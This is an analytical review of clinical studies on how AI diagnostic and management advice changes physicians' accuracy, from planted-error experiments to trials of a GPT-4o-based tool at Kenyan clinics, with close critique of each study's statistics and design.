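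The authors' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant and provided the licence to use it. Some features of the study limit the influence this could have had. Three practising family physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing whether the doctor had seen the AI's suggestions, and the researchers published their data and code.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the main measure was whether any of them was right. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, this Top-3 accuracy was 74.6 percent with the AI and 62.3 percent without it, a gain of 12.3 points (95 percent interval 2.7 to 22.6). The raw figures were 75 and 65 percent. Raw and adjusted figures can differ because the researchers decided separately for each consultation whether the doctor would have the AI. One doctor had it in 15 of 20 consultations and another in only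 7, so a simple average mixes the effect of the AI with differences between the doctors.

The gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic, where doctors see easier cases and can look things up. The gain for the first diagnosis alone was 9.2 points, but this was less certain, with an interval from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 20.1 points.

The AI's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations with visible advice, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's error in 29 of these (57 percent). That rate overstates how often doctors deferred to the AI, because they often made the same error without seeing its advice. The AI was also wrong in 47 of the consultations with hidden advice, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 19 of these (40 percent).

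A doctor *shares* an error with the AI when both give the same wrong answer, and *adopts* it only if the advice led to that answer. Doctors who couldn't see the advice can't have adopted its errors, so their 40 percent rate of shared errors estimates how often the two would agree on a wrong diagnosis anyway. At that rate, we would expect about 21 shared errors in the 51 consultations with visible advice, even if the doctors had ignored it. The advice may therefore have caused about 8 of the 29 shared errors in those consultations. Counting all 29 as adopted would overstate the AI's influence more than threefold.

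Cusacovich and colleagues make much the same distinction, calling a match with hidden advice "error concordance rather than true adoption". But they treat a match with visible advice as adoption, or at least possible adoption, which attributes too much to the advice. A doctor who saw the wrong diagnosis might have given it anyway. Comparing the two groups can provide an estimate of how many errors doctors adopted, but it can't show which errors those were.

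Doctors and AI can make the same mistakes without consulting each other, because a rare disease can look like a common one to both. In this study they also had the same information, since the assistant heard only the conversation that the doctor was leading. If a breathless patient had a clot in the lung after a long flight and the doctor never asked about travel, both might diagnose a chest infection. The visible assistant could suggest further questions, which might have prevented some of these errors.

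The remaining difference between the groups is uncertain. After adjustment, the odds of matching the AI's error were 2.08 times as high with visible advice (95 percent interval 0.89 to 5.19). The adjusted difference was 17.0 percentage points (interval -2.7 to 36.8). Chance could explain the result, but the data are also compatible with doctors adopting the AI's error in more than a third of the consultations where it was wrong. The study had fewer than 100 such consultations, too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

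### How many right diagnoses were lost?

Counting shared errors still measures a loss in accuracy only indirectly, because a doctor who adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis might otherwise have chosen a different wrong one. Subtracting the right answers that matched the AI from all the right answers in the published totals gives an estimate of how often the first diagnosis was right despite a wrong suggestion.

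| When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis was | Advice visible (51 consultations) | Advice hidden (47 consultations) |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong diagnosis | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |
| A different wrong diagnosis | about 16 (31%) | about 14 (30%) |
| Right | about 6 (12%) | about 14 (30%) |

Doctors who could see the AI's wrong suggestion were right about 18 percentage points less often than doctors who couldn't. The share of other wrong diagnoses hardly changed, which suggests that the additional diagnoses matching the AI's suggestion mostly replaced right ones. If so, the wrong advice made those decisions worse, and doctors missed roughly three in five of the first diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

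That estimate is uncertain because it compares 6 right answers with 14, and the same doctors and cases recur across consultations. The researchers could also select these consultations only after the AI had made its mistakes, so the comparison isn't cleanly randomised. Seeing the AI's advice may have changed what the doctors asked, and therefore the information the AI received and the mistakes it made. But the AI was wrong in 36 percent of consultations with visible advice and 39 percent with hidden advice, so any distortion from this may be small.

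When the AI's suggestion was right, doctors agreed with it in 73 of the 89 consultations where they could see it (82 percent) and in 47 of the 73 where it was hidden (64 percent). Right advice therefore seems to have raised accuracy by about 18 points, about as much as wrong advice lowered it, and the doctors gained on average because the AI was right more often than not.

The Spanish study also provides tentative evidence that AI advice is riskier on cases that doctors can manage alone. The researchers sorted the cases by how often doctors without the AI got them right. With the AI, accuracy rose by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter and fell by 7.7 points (interval 0.6 to 16.3) in the easiest.

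However, the sorting method exaggerates the pattern. The 120 consultations without the AI were spread over 40 cases, about three per case. If all three doctors happened to get a case right, it counted as easy, and the doctors with AI could only equal them or do worse. The reverse was true of cases that all three got wrong. Cusacovich and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a hypothesis. A proper test would use one group of doctors to measure how difficult the cases are and another to measure the effect of the AI.

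### Why the size of the fall varies so much

The largest falls come from comparing performance with wrong advice to performance with right advice. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read 50 images with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated 79.7 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Like the gap in the planted-error trial, these falls of about 60 and 37 points include both the loss of help from right advice and the errors caused by wrong advice.

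Performance falls less when the comparison is with unaided clinicians. The estimated fall is about 18 points in the Spanish study and almost zero for the primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs.

But accuracy in the skin experiment had little room to fall. In the Spanish consultations where the AI was wrong, doctors who couldn't see its suggestion were right about 30 percent of the time, so seeing it could have lowered accuracy by at most about 30 percentage points. On a case that nearly every clinician gets right alone, accuracy could fall by close to 100 points. A reported fall in accuracy therefore means little without the unaided accuracy on the same cases.

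These experiments support the claim that clinicians diagnose less accurately with wrong advice than with right advice, even after training. The evidence that wrong advice leaves clinicians worse off than no advice is weaker, and it doesn't establish a typical size for that loss. The planted-error trial and the Spanish simulation both used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A better model should be wrong less often, but clinicians won't necessarily be better at rejecting its wrong advice.

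## How often do decisions get worse in ordinary evaluations?

When researchers don't plant errors in an AI's advice, the share of decisions that change from right to wrong seems to be small. It was about 3 percent in two studies that counted such changes. Both tested AI systems that classify medical images, which return a label or highlight a suspicious area rather than write advice. Researchers have mostly tested language models in ways that can't produce such a count.

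### Two studies that counted both directions

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear doctors (three professors and ten residents) diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums. The doctors classified each photograph as chronic otitis media (here, a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind it) or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs in a different order, with the AI's answer on the screen. The AI gave a label with no explanation or confidence score, and it was correct on 95 of the 100 photographs.

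| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 787 | 46 (worsened) | 833 |
| Wrong at first | 384 (corrected) | 83 | 467 |
| Total | 1,171 | 129 | 1,300 |

Accuracy rose from 64 to 90 percent. The 46 worsened answers are 3.5 percent of all assessments and 5.5 percent of the answers that were right at first.

The professors gained the least from the AI, correcting 48 answers and worsening 15, while the senior residents corrected 155 and worsened 11. Professors had fewer mistakes to correct, and some changed a correct answer of "neither" to one of the two diseases after seeing the AI's label. There were only three professors, though, so one person's habits could explain much of the difference.

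In 33 of the 46 worsened answers, the AI had agreed with the doctor's correct first answer, and the doctor then changed it to a worse one. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to doctors' inconsistency over three months, which seems the most likely explanation. That leaves 13 answers that wrong advice could have changed.

The AI had few chances to do this kind of damage. The published counts imply that the doctor was right at first and the AI wrong in only 41 to 46 of the 1,300 assessments. But in roughly three in ten of those cases, the doctor changed to a wrong answer.

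The other study concerns Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed an experiment in which 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, looked for cancerous or precancerous areas in videos of the condition. They watched half of the videos first without AI and then with it, and the other half in the reverse order. The AI marked suspicious areas with a heat map.

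The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of answers, each with one answer given without AI and one with it. The endoscopists got 710 right without AI and changed 31 of those to wrong answers with it. They also corrected 91 wrong answers, so accuracy rose from 69 to 74 percent. Answers got worse in 3.0 percent of all pairs, or 4.4 percent of the pairs where the answer without AI was right.

The paper's abstract mistakenly gives a higher figure, that 9 percent of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. The 9 percent is 11 of the 122 changes of answer that endoscopists made when the AI was right.

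Those 11 cases are odd because the endoscopist abandoned a right answer that the AI agreed with. Five came from the four experts. Roser and colleagues attribute them to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust a computer's advice, and report that experts were significantly more likely than the others to make this kind of change. Aversion could explain why an expert keeps a wrong answer, but it doesn't easily explain why an expert would give up a right one that the AI agrees with, unless they distrust the AI so much that they treat its agreement as evidence against an answer.

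The statistical result is also weaker than it seems. It appears to compare right answers lost as a share of all the answers people changed when the AI was right, which is 5 of 21 for experts and 6 of 76 for the rest. As a share of the right answers they could have lost, the figures are 5 of 183 and 6 of 457, and chance could easily produce that difference.

When the AI was wrong, 20 of the 70 answers the endoscopists had right without it became wrong (29 percent), close to the three in ten in the ear study. The overall rates in both studies were therefore low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong when the clinician was right, not because clinicians were good at resisting wrong advice. A less accurate tool would probably have worsened more decisions.

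### Answers that change without any advice

Doctors who see the same image twice don't always give the same answer. Suppose a doctor reads 100 images without AI. She always gets 60 of them right, and she is so unsure about the other 40 that she has an even chance of getting each one right, so her total is about 80. If she reads the images again a few months later, still without AI, she will get about 80 right again, but about 10 of her right answers will have become wrong and about 10 of her wrong answers will have become right.

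Now suppose a researcher shows the clinician an AI's advice during the second reading, and the clinician ignores it. The researcher will still count 10 worsened and 10 corrected decisions. This *test-retest noise* cancels out in the average, so it barely distorts an estimate of the net effect, but it can badly inflate a count of worsened decisions.

A before-and-after study therefore needs a control group that answers twice without advice. If 6 percent of decisions go from right to wrong in the group with advice and 4 percent do so in the control group, the advice added about 2 percentage points. The comparison gives a fair idea of how many decisions the advice worsened, but it can't identify which ones.

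A control group also shows how much people improve just by answering a second time. Every doctor in the ear study answered first without AI and then with it three months later. Junior residents can learn a lot in three months, which may explain some of the 384 corrections. Roser and colleagues reversed the order for half of their videos, which helps with this problem, but they left no gap between the two viewings. Neither study had anyone answer twice without AI.

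The ear study allows a rough guess at the noise. When the doctor's first answer and the AI's label were both right, the doctor's second answer was wrong in about 4 percent of cases. At that rate, noise alone would turn about 35 of the 833 right first answers into wrong ones, and wrong advice would account for about 11 of the 46 losses. The real noise may be greater, because seeing the AI agree probably stopped some doctors from changing their minds, and doctors may also waver over the photographs that mislead an AI.

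The endoscopists' confidence ratings also suggest that they were unsure of many of the answers they lost. Before seeing the AI's advice, they rated their confidence in those answers at 2.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 9. The pathology experts' 38 losses in 560 estimates of tumour cells, or 6.8 percent, may likewise include many estimates they were unsure of.

The choice of cases can also make the count of worsened decisions too low. Yi and colleagues kept only photographs on which two otologists had independently agreed, and they didn't record how many they excluded. The test is therefore probably missing ambiguous ears, where both doctors and AI are most likely to go wrong.

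Some evaluations include no AI mistakes, so they can't detect decisions that wrong advice made worse. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency physicians looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with help from an AI that was right about every image. A study like this can record physicians keeping a wrong reading despite correct advice, but the authors acknowledge that their results can't show how physicians respond to realistic errors.

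### What the GPT-4 studies recorded

The best-known trials of language models used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so their scores don't indicate how physicians would do with a current model. Their designs are still worth examining because newer studies use similar ones.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, randomly assigned 92 physicians to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to five written cases, answering open questions about which tests to order, how to treat the patient and what to tell them. The cases unfolded in stages, and the physicians couldn't change earlier answers. Those with GPT-4 earned 43.0 percent of the available points, and those without it earned 35.7 percent. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (95 percent interval 2.7 to 10.2).

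The scoring gave points for reasonable answers and deducted none for bad ones, so a physician who copied a dangerous suggestion into an otherwise good plan lost no points. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the advantage to 3.7 points.

The version in *Nature Medicine*, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, adds an assessment of potential harm. Reviewers found potential for mild-to-moderate harm in 4.0 percent of responses with GPT-4 and 5.3 percent without it. They found potential for severe harm in 7.7 percent with GPT-4 and 7.5 percent without it.

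That is somewhat reassuring, but each group produced only about 14 or 15 responses with potential for severe harm. With so few, the true rate with GPT-4 could have been about five percentage points higher or lower than the rate without it. Even if the true rates were equal, GPT-4 could have removed severe errors from some plans and introduced them into others.

Nobody can recover worsened decisions from this trial, because each physician answered each case only once.

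A smaller study, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), did collect both answers. The researchers showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a walk, then asked four multiple-choice questions about the case. After answering each one, the physicians saw advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. Half the physicians saw a white man in the video and half saw a Black woman, because the researchers also wanted to know whether the advice would worsen racial or gender bias. They found no sign that it did.

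Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent in the group that saw the man and from 63 to 80 percent in the group that saw the woman. Across both groups, right answers rose from about 110 to about 145 out of 200. The published averages don't show whether physicians corrected 35 answers and worsened none, or corrected 45 and worsened 10. The raw scores could settle this, and *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (2023), a preprint of the study, offers them on request. But the study had no control group, so the count would still include changes that physicians would have made on reflection alone.

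On one question, at most six physicians could have switched from the right answer to a wrong one, because only six (12 percent) chose the right answer at first. The question asked what to do with the patient immediately. The right answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department, but most physicians initially preferred an urgent stress test in two or three days.

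For that question, everyone saw the same pre-written GPT-4 response, which favoured the emergency department. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. If they had used one of those responses, the six physicians who were right would have received wrong advice, and the majority would have had their mistake confirmed. A study that shows every participant the same saved answer measures the effect of that answer, which may not be typical of the tool.

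### Few harmful edits in a guideline study

The most useful count for a language model comes from a small Google study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). The study used written patient scenarios based on *BMJ Best Practice*, a medical reference work. Nine primary care physicians wrote management plans for 200 of these scenarios, one physician per scenario. They could look things up but not use AI. Immediately after submitting each plan, they saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and could revise the plan.

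Another Gemini model graded the plans in four tiers, from a major deviation from the guidance to full adherence. After the advice, the number of plans in the top tier rose from 101 to 140. Across all tiers, 51 plans moved up at least one tier and 6 moved down, so the physicians worsened at most 6 of the 101 plans that fully followed the guidance at first.

Test-retest noise is less of a worry here than with the images, because the physicians were editing a plan they had already written and could leave it unchanged. But Bergamaschi and colleagues had no group that revised without AI, and they acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

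Five of the six plans that got worse were in the 95 scenarios set in an ordinary primary care clinic, where 16 plans improved. In the 105 hospital and specialist scenarios, 35 plans improved and one got worse. This fits the Spanish simulation's suggestion that AI advice is riskier on cases doctors can manage alone. The comparison also avoids that study's statistical problem, because the researchers sorted the scenarios by type of care rather than by how well the physicians had done on them. However, the five-to-one difference could be due to chance.

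The researchers also looked for harmful changes within each plan. Physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0 percent of scenarios, dropped a necessary test in 3.5 percent, and dropped a necessary treatment, referral or follow-up in 0.5 percent. These categories may overlap, so between 8 and 16 of the 200 plans contained a harmful change. Only 6 plans were downgraded, so at least two must have got worse in some respect without falling a tier, and counting only downgrades misses them.

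The experiments on wrong diagnoses can't capture omissions such as dropping a test that the physician had intended to order. Physicians did sometimes remove necessary steps after consulting an AI, though only in seven cases out of 200. The results don't show whether the AI advised against the test or whether it just didn't mention the test and the physician took that to mean it was unnecessary, but either may have happened.

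All of these counts depend on an automated grader. It gave the same grade as physicians for 89 percent of the plans in a check, but the researchers ran that check only on plans written by the AI. An 11 percent disagreement rate could easily create or hide a handful of downgrades. Bergamaschi and colleagues also point out that a detailed checklist tends to reward thoroughness. A physician who adds unnecessary tests to a sensible plan may lose few points or even gain some.

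### GPT-5.4 and 101 generalists

Wu and colleagues' study of 101 American generalists is much larger and used a newer model, but we can't tell from it how often decisions got worse. Each physician wrote plans for six cases. For two they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they had a GPT-5.4 chat window, and for two they could use anything they liked, including commercial medical AI tools. The order varied between physicians. An automated grader scored the 606 plans for missing and inappropriate actions, giving more weight to potentially severe ones.

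The study used a crossover design, in which every physician works under every condition, so that a few unusually able physicians in one group can't distort the result. The plans scored significantly higher on average in both conditions that allowed AI, although Wu and colleagues call the gains modest.

In the records, 72 of the 101 physicians offered GPT-5.4 sent it at least one message, across 222 cases, so the other 29 apparently never tried it. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more wasn't associated with a better plan.

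The gap in scores was wider when the researchers compared plans by whether the physician had actually used AI. Wu and colleagues point out that this comparison is less trustworthy than the randomised one. Physicians chose when to use AI, and those who used it may have been more skilled or working on easier cases.

As in the planted-error trial, physicians who ignore the tool lower the measured harm as well as the measured benefit. If half the physicians in a trial ignore it and its advice worsens 4 percent of the other half's decisions, the rate for the whole group is 2 percent, which understates the risk for a clinician who consults the tool every time.

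When physicians left a good suggestion out of their plans, it was a missed correction if they would have left that step out without the suggestion too. Some of these omissions may not be mistakes, because many of the missing actions in this set of cases concerned follow-up or advice to the patient, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge a generalist may not consider part of the answer.

Researchers could also search the same chat records for inappropriate actions that GPT-5.4 suggested and the physician then put in the plan. The published comparison counts only *appropriate* actions that one side suggested and the other missed. Counting copied mistakes would show how often physicians adopted bad suggestions, but not how often those suggestions made their decisions worse, because nobody recorded what the physicians had intended to do before opening the chat.

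### What two averages can and can't reveal

Most trials of language models report only two averages, one with AI and one without. If clinicians are right in 75 percent of cases unaided and 85 percent with AI, the AI could have worsened anywhere from 0 to 15 percent of decisions.

To see why, divide 100 cases into the usual four groups: *r* cases that are right both ways, *w* worsened, *c* corrected and *x* wrong both ways. The two averages give

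- right unaided: *r* + *w* = 75
- right with AI: *r* + *c* = 85
- wrong with AI: *w* + *x* = 15

Because none of the four numbers can be negative, the last line means that *w* can't exceed 15. Subtracting the first line from the second gives *c* = *w* + 10, so every extra worsened decision requires an extra corrected one. The averages don't restrict *w* any further, and it can be anywhere from 0 to 15.

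| | Fewest worsened | Most worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 75 | 60 |
| Worsened | 0 | 15 |
| Corrected | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong both ways | 15 | 0 |

The AI could be causing clinicians to get wrong anywhere from none to one in five of the decisions they would have got right without it. A trial that reports only the averages can't distinguish between these extremes, however many physicians take part.

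More generally, if *U* is the percentage right unaided and *A* the percentage right with AI, then

max(0, *U* − *A*) ≤ *w* ≤ min(*U*, 100 − *A*).

The lower limit is above zero only if average accuracy falls. The upper limit is the share of decisions clinicians got right without AI or the share they got wrong with it, whichever is smaller. It shrinks as accuracy with AI rises, so if clinicians with AI are right 97 percent of the time, at most 3 percent of decisions can have got worse.

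The true figure is unlikely to be near the top of the range. In the example, 15 percent would mean that clinicians get no case wrong both with and without help, but most sets of cases include a few that they get wrong either way. In the ear study, the averages alone were consistent with any rate up to 9.9 percent, and the observed rate was 3.5 percent. In the Barrett's study, they were consistent with any rate up to 25.5 percent, and the observed rate was 3.0 percent. Both are image studies, though, and written advice about treatment may not have the same effect.

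The range is widest when the AI seems to make no difference. If accuracy is 75 percent both with and without it, up to 25 percent of decisions could have got worse while as many improved. This could have happened in the American trial of 50 physicians, in which GPT-4 barely changed the scores. GPT-4 on its own had a median of 92 percent on the same cases, as Sánchez notes, so the physicians had plenty of good advice available. They may have ignored it, or corrected some answers and spoiled nearly as many others. The trial didn't test either explanation. The explanation matters because physicians need encouragement to rely on the AI more if they ignore good advice and less if they follow bad advice.

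Researchers can narrow the range without collecting first answers if they report accuracy case by case. Suppose that half of the cases in the example are easy and half are hard. With AI, accuracy falls from 100 to 90 percent on the easy cases and rises from 50 to 80 percent on the hard ones. Overall accuracy still rises from 75 to 85 percent, but 10 percent of the decisions on easy cases got worse, so at least 5 percent of all decisions did.

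This requires many answers to each case. Wu and colleagues have about two per case in each condition, so some cases would appear to get worse by luck. The same problem exaggerated the losses on easy cases in the Spanish simulation. The management trial has only five cases but dozens of answers to each, so its data might suit this approach, although its scores would first have to be converted into right and wrong decisions.

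### The rates so far

The rate of worsened decisions depends on the denominator. The 31 lost answers in the Barrett's study are 3.0 percent of all answers, 4.4 percent of those that were right without AI, and 25 percent of those that changed. A hospital estimating its total losses needs the share of all answers, while a clinician who wants to know the risk to a decision she already has right needs the share of right first answers. The share of changed answers is a poor guide to risk because it rises when clinicians correct fewer mistakes, even if they lose no more right answers than before.

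The numbers in the table also measure different things. The image studies count diagnoses rather than actionable decisions, while the guideline study grades whole plans. None of the studies followed patients.

| Study | Worsened, out of all decisions | Worsened, out of those right at first | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues, ear images | 46 of 1,300 (3.5%) | 46 of 833 (5.5%) | A group that answers twice without AI; ambiguous images |
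| Roser and colleagues, Barrett's videos | 31 of 1,034 (3.0%) | 31 of 710 (4.4%) | A group that answers twice without AI |
| Bergamaschi and colleagues, guideline scenarios | At most 6 of 200 (3.0%) | At most 6 of 101 (5.9%) | A group that revises without AI; a check of the grader on physicians' own plans |
| Goh and colleagues, chest pain | Unpublished, out of 200 | Unpublished, out of about 110 | The raw scores; a group that reconsiders without AI; more than one case |
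| Goh and colleagues, management with GPT-4 | Not recoverable | Not recoverable | First answers; penalties for wrong answers |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Not recoverable | Not recoverable | First answers; a count of inappropriate advice that physicians adopted |

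## What has happened when these tools were used with real patients?

In four studies, clinicians consulted language models about real patients. Three took place at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya and one at two clinics in Nigeria. Reviewers who read the notes generally preferred the decisions clinicians made with the tool, but none of the studies has shown that patients did better.

### Risks removed and risks added

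The safety review by Agweyu and colleagues covered a random sample of 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024, when clinicians at the Kenyan clinics used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. The advice matched local guidelines in 99 percent of the sample, but that figure includes advice that only mostly matched, so some of it could still be harmful. The reviewers found 115 responses (7.8 percent) potentially harmful, and rated the safety concern as major in 37 of them and minor in the other 78.

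The clinicians' own plans were risky more often than the advice was, so the tool had many chances to help.

| What happened | Consultations |
|---|---|
| The plan was risky and the advice removed the risk fully | 67 |
| The plan was risky and the advice removed the risk partly | 51 |
| The clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful advice | 362 |
| The clinician kept a risky plan and had no helpful advice | 58 |
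| The advice was harmful and the clinician adopted it fully | 25 |
| The advice was harmful and the clinician adopted it partly | 42 |
| The advice was harmful and the clinician did not act on it | 48 |

The tool made 118 plans safer, and harmful advice reached the final record in 67 consultations. The paper's abstract mistakenly says the tool fully removed the risk in all 118. In one of the successes, the patient was a child with a cough and abdominal pain. The tool suggested constipation as a possible cause of the child's long-standing soiling, and the clinician examined the child and added laxatives and a toilet routine to the plan. In one of the failures, a clinician followed the advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

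Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians took up 58 percent of the harmful advice but only 22 percent of the beneficial advice, and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. The comparison isn't fair. When the researchers reviewed the cases with a major safety concern again, they found that most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's note. A clinician can "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas taking up beneficial advice means changing the plan. Clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62 percent of consultations, so inertia alone would produce a gap in this direction. The second review did not cover the 78 minor cases, so some of the gap may still be real.

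The finding that no patient came to harm is also weaker than it sounds. Penda's own clinical quality team checked the patients' follow-up records and any incident reports. A patient who got worse and went to another hospital might not appear in either. At least three of the ten authors work for Penda, and two of them helped set the standard that the researchers used to calibrate the reviewers.

### The Penda study with OpenAI

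*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* evaluated the next version of the tool, which checks the record automatically each time a clinician completes a section. It shows a green tick if it detects no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge the pop-up but can leave the plan unchanged.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. OpenAI, which makes the underlying GPT-4o model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and employs seven of the 18 authors. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

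OpenAI selected 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. For visits from March onwards, the physicians found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent interval 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) when the clinician had the tool.

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a centre for diagnostic excellence in San Francisco, warns that the high baseline error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the reductions. A high baseline does inflate the paper's estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda, though it doesn't by itself inflate a percentage reduction.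 If more than half of visits contain a treatment error, many of those errors are probably not very serious.

The raters also disagreed a lot. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to hide a real effect rather than create a false one. A shared preference for fuller notes is a bigger concern because it could have favored the tool. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement was a 32 percent fall in errors in history-taking, which raters could judge only from what the clinician wrote down.

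The tool had no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment until Penda pushed clinicians to respond to it. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 17 percent fewer errors in history-taking and 14 percent fewer in choosing tests. But they made only 6 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 4 percent fewer treatment errors, and chance could easily explain both differences. Penda then introduced coaching and told clinicians how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their colleagues. That probably improved care, but it also gave clinicians a reason to write whatever cleared the alert. When language models rather than physicians rated the notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19 to 22 percent. The paper acknowledges that this may be because the clinicians were already writing for a language model.

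Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 60 percent of patients have no outcome data. The groups also did not differ in how often patients came back unexpectedly or went elsewhere for care.

Whether patients go elsewhere is an awkward measure of quality. Of the patients who received an inappropriate drug, 7.9 percent sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate drugs. Presumably some had wanted the inappropriate drug and were satisfied to get it. A tool that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could therefore improve care while causing more patients to go elsewhere.

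To look for harm caused by the advice, the researchers relied on Penda's existing incident reports, which any member of staff can file. Penda's quality team reviewed each report and judged whether the tool had contributed to the harm or could have prevented it. The tool had also run in the background for the group without AI, hidden from the clinicians, so the team could see what it would have advised. There were 12 reports, seven from the AI group and five from the group without it.

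Each group had one death. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear, and the clinician may never have seen them. In three other AI-group reports, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. One of these patients received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy. The team found no case where the tool's advice created a new risk.

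This search could miss a lot. The twelve reports from nearly 40,000 visits amount to about three in 10,000, while the raters found treatment errors in around half of the visits they read. An incident report is filed only if someone notices the injury and suspects that the care was at fault. A patient who takes the wrong drug on the tool's advice and recovers slowly is unlikely to prompt one. The team also counted the tool's lack of a warning about the unsafe drug as a failure to prevent harm. That is reasonable if the clinician would have prescribed the drug anyway, but a clinician who expects a warning may check less carefully when none appears.

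### The randomised trial

The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured outcomes much more thoroughly. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits, and pairs of family physicians then judged whether treatment had failed. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which patients' clinicians had the tool. Failure meant that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

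The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health organisation in Seattle, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool but had no role in the study. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

The analysis covered 9,347 of the 9,702 eligible consultations included in the study. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.08). That corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more.

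The result probably changed direction after adjustment because the AI and control groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 in the AI group and 585 in the control group. If patients at some clinics are more likely to get worse, a raw comparison partly reflects where people were treated. The adjustment is therefore sensible, but a result that changes direction under adjustment isn't strong evidence of benefit. A simple calculation from the raw figures, which ignores the grouping of patients by clinician, gives a range from about four fewer failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group to seven more. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group, which could matter because each group had only about 100 failures.

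The researchers recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths), and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. In the analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. The interval for the odds of either outcome runs from 70 percent lower to 94 percent higher in the AI group than in the control group. At the top of that range, the tool would cause roughly three additional deaths or hospitalisations per 1,000 patients, a serious harm that the trial could not rule out.

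The trial also couldn't detect injuries that take more than two weeks to appear, such as those from an overlooked cancer or years of untreated high blood pressure. It provides little evidence about very sick patients, because the researchers excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral.

In the paper's abstract, the researchers write that the tool "was safe". In the University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, one of them says that AI can be "integrated safely" into clinical work. But in the paper's discussion, they warn against treating the lack of an observed difference as evidence that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. They estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

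Reviewers did rate the quality of care higher with the tool. They read the notes from 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 71 percent higher (interval 25 to 134 percent). The improvement in diagnosis was about the same size.

Yet the researchers found no clear improvement in the decisions they checked. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 degrees, antibiotic use was correct for 42 percent in the AI group and 46 percent in the control group. Prescribing for malaria and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure did not differ significantly either. Some of these groups were small, so the study could have missed real improvements. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which suggests the tool changed some prescriptions and not just the notes.

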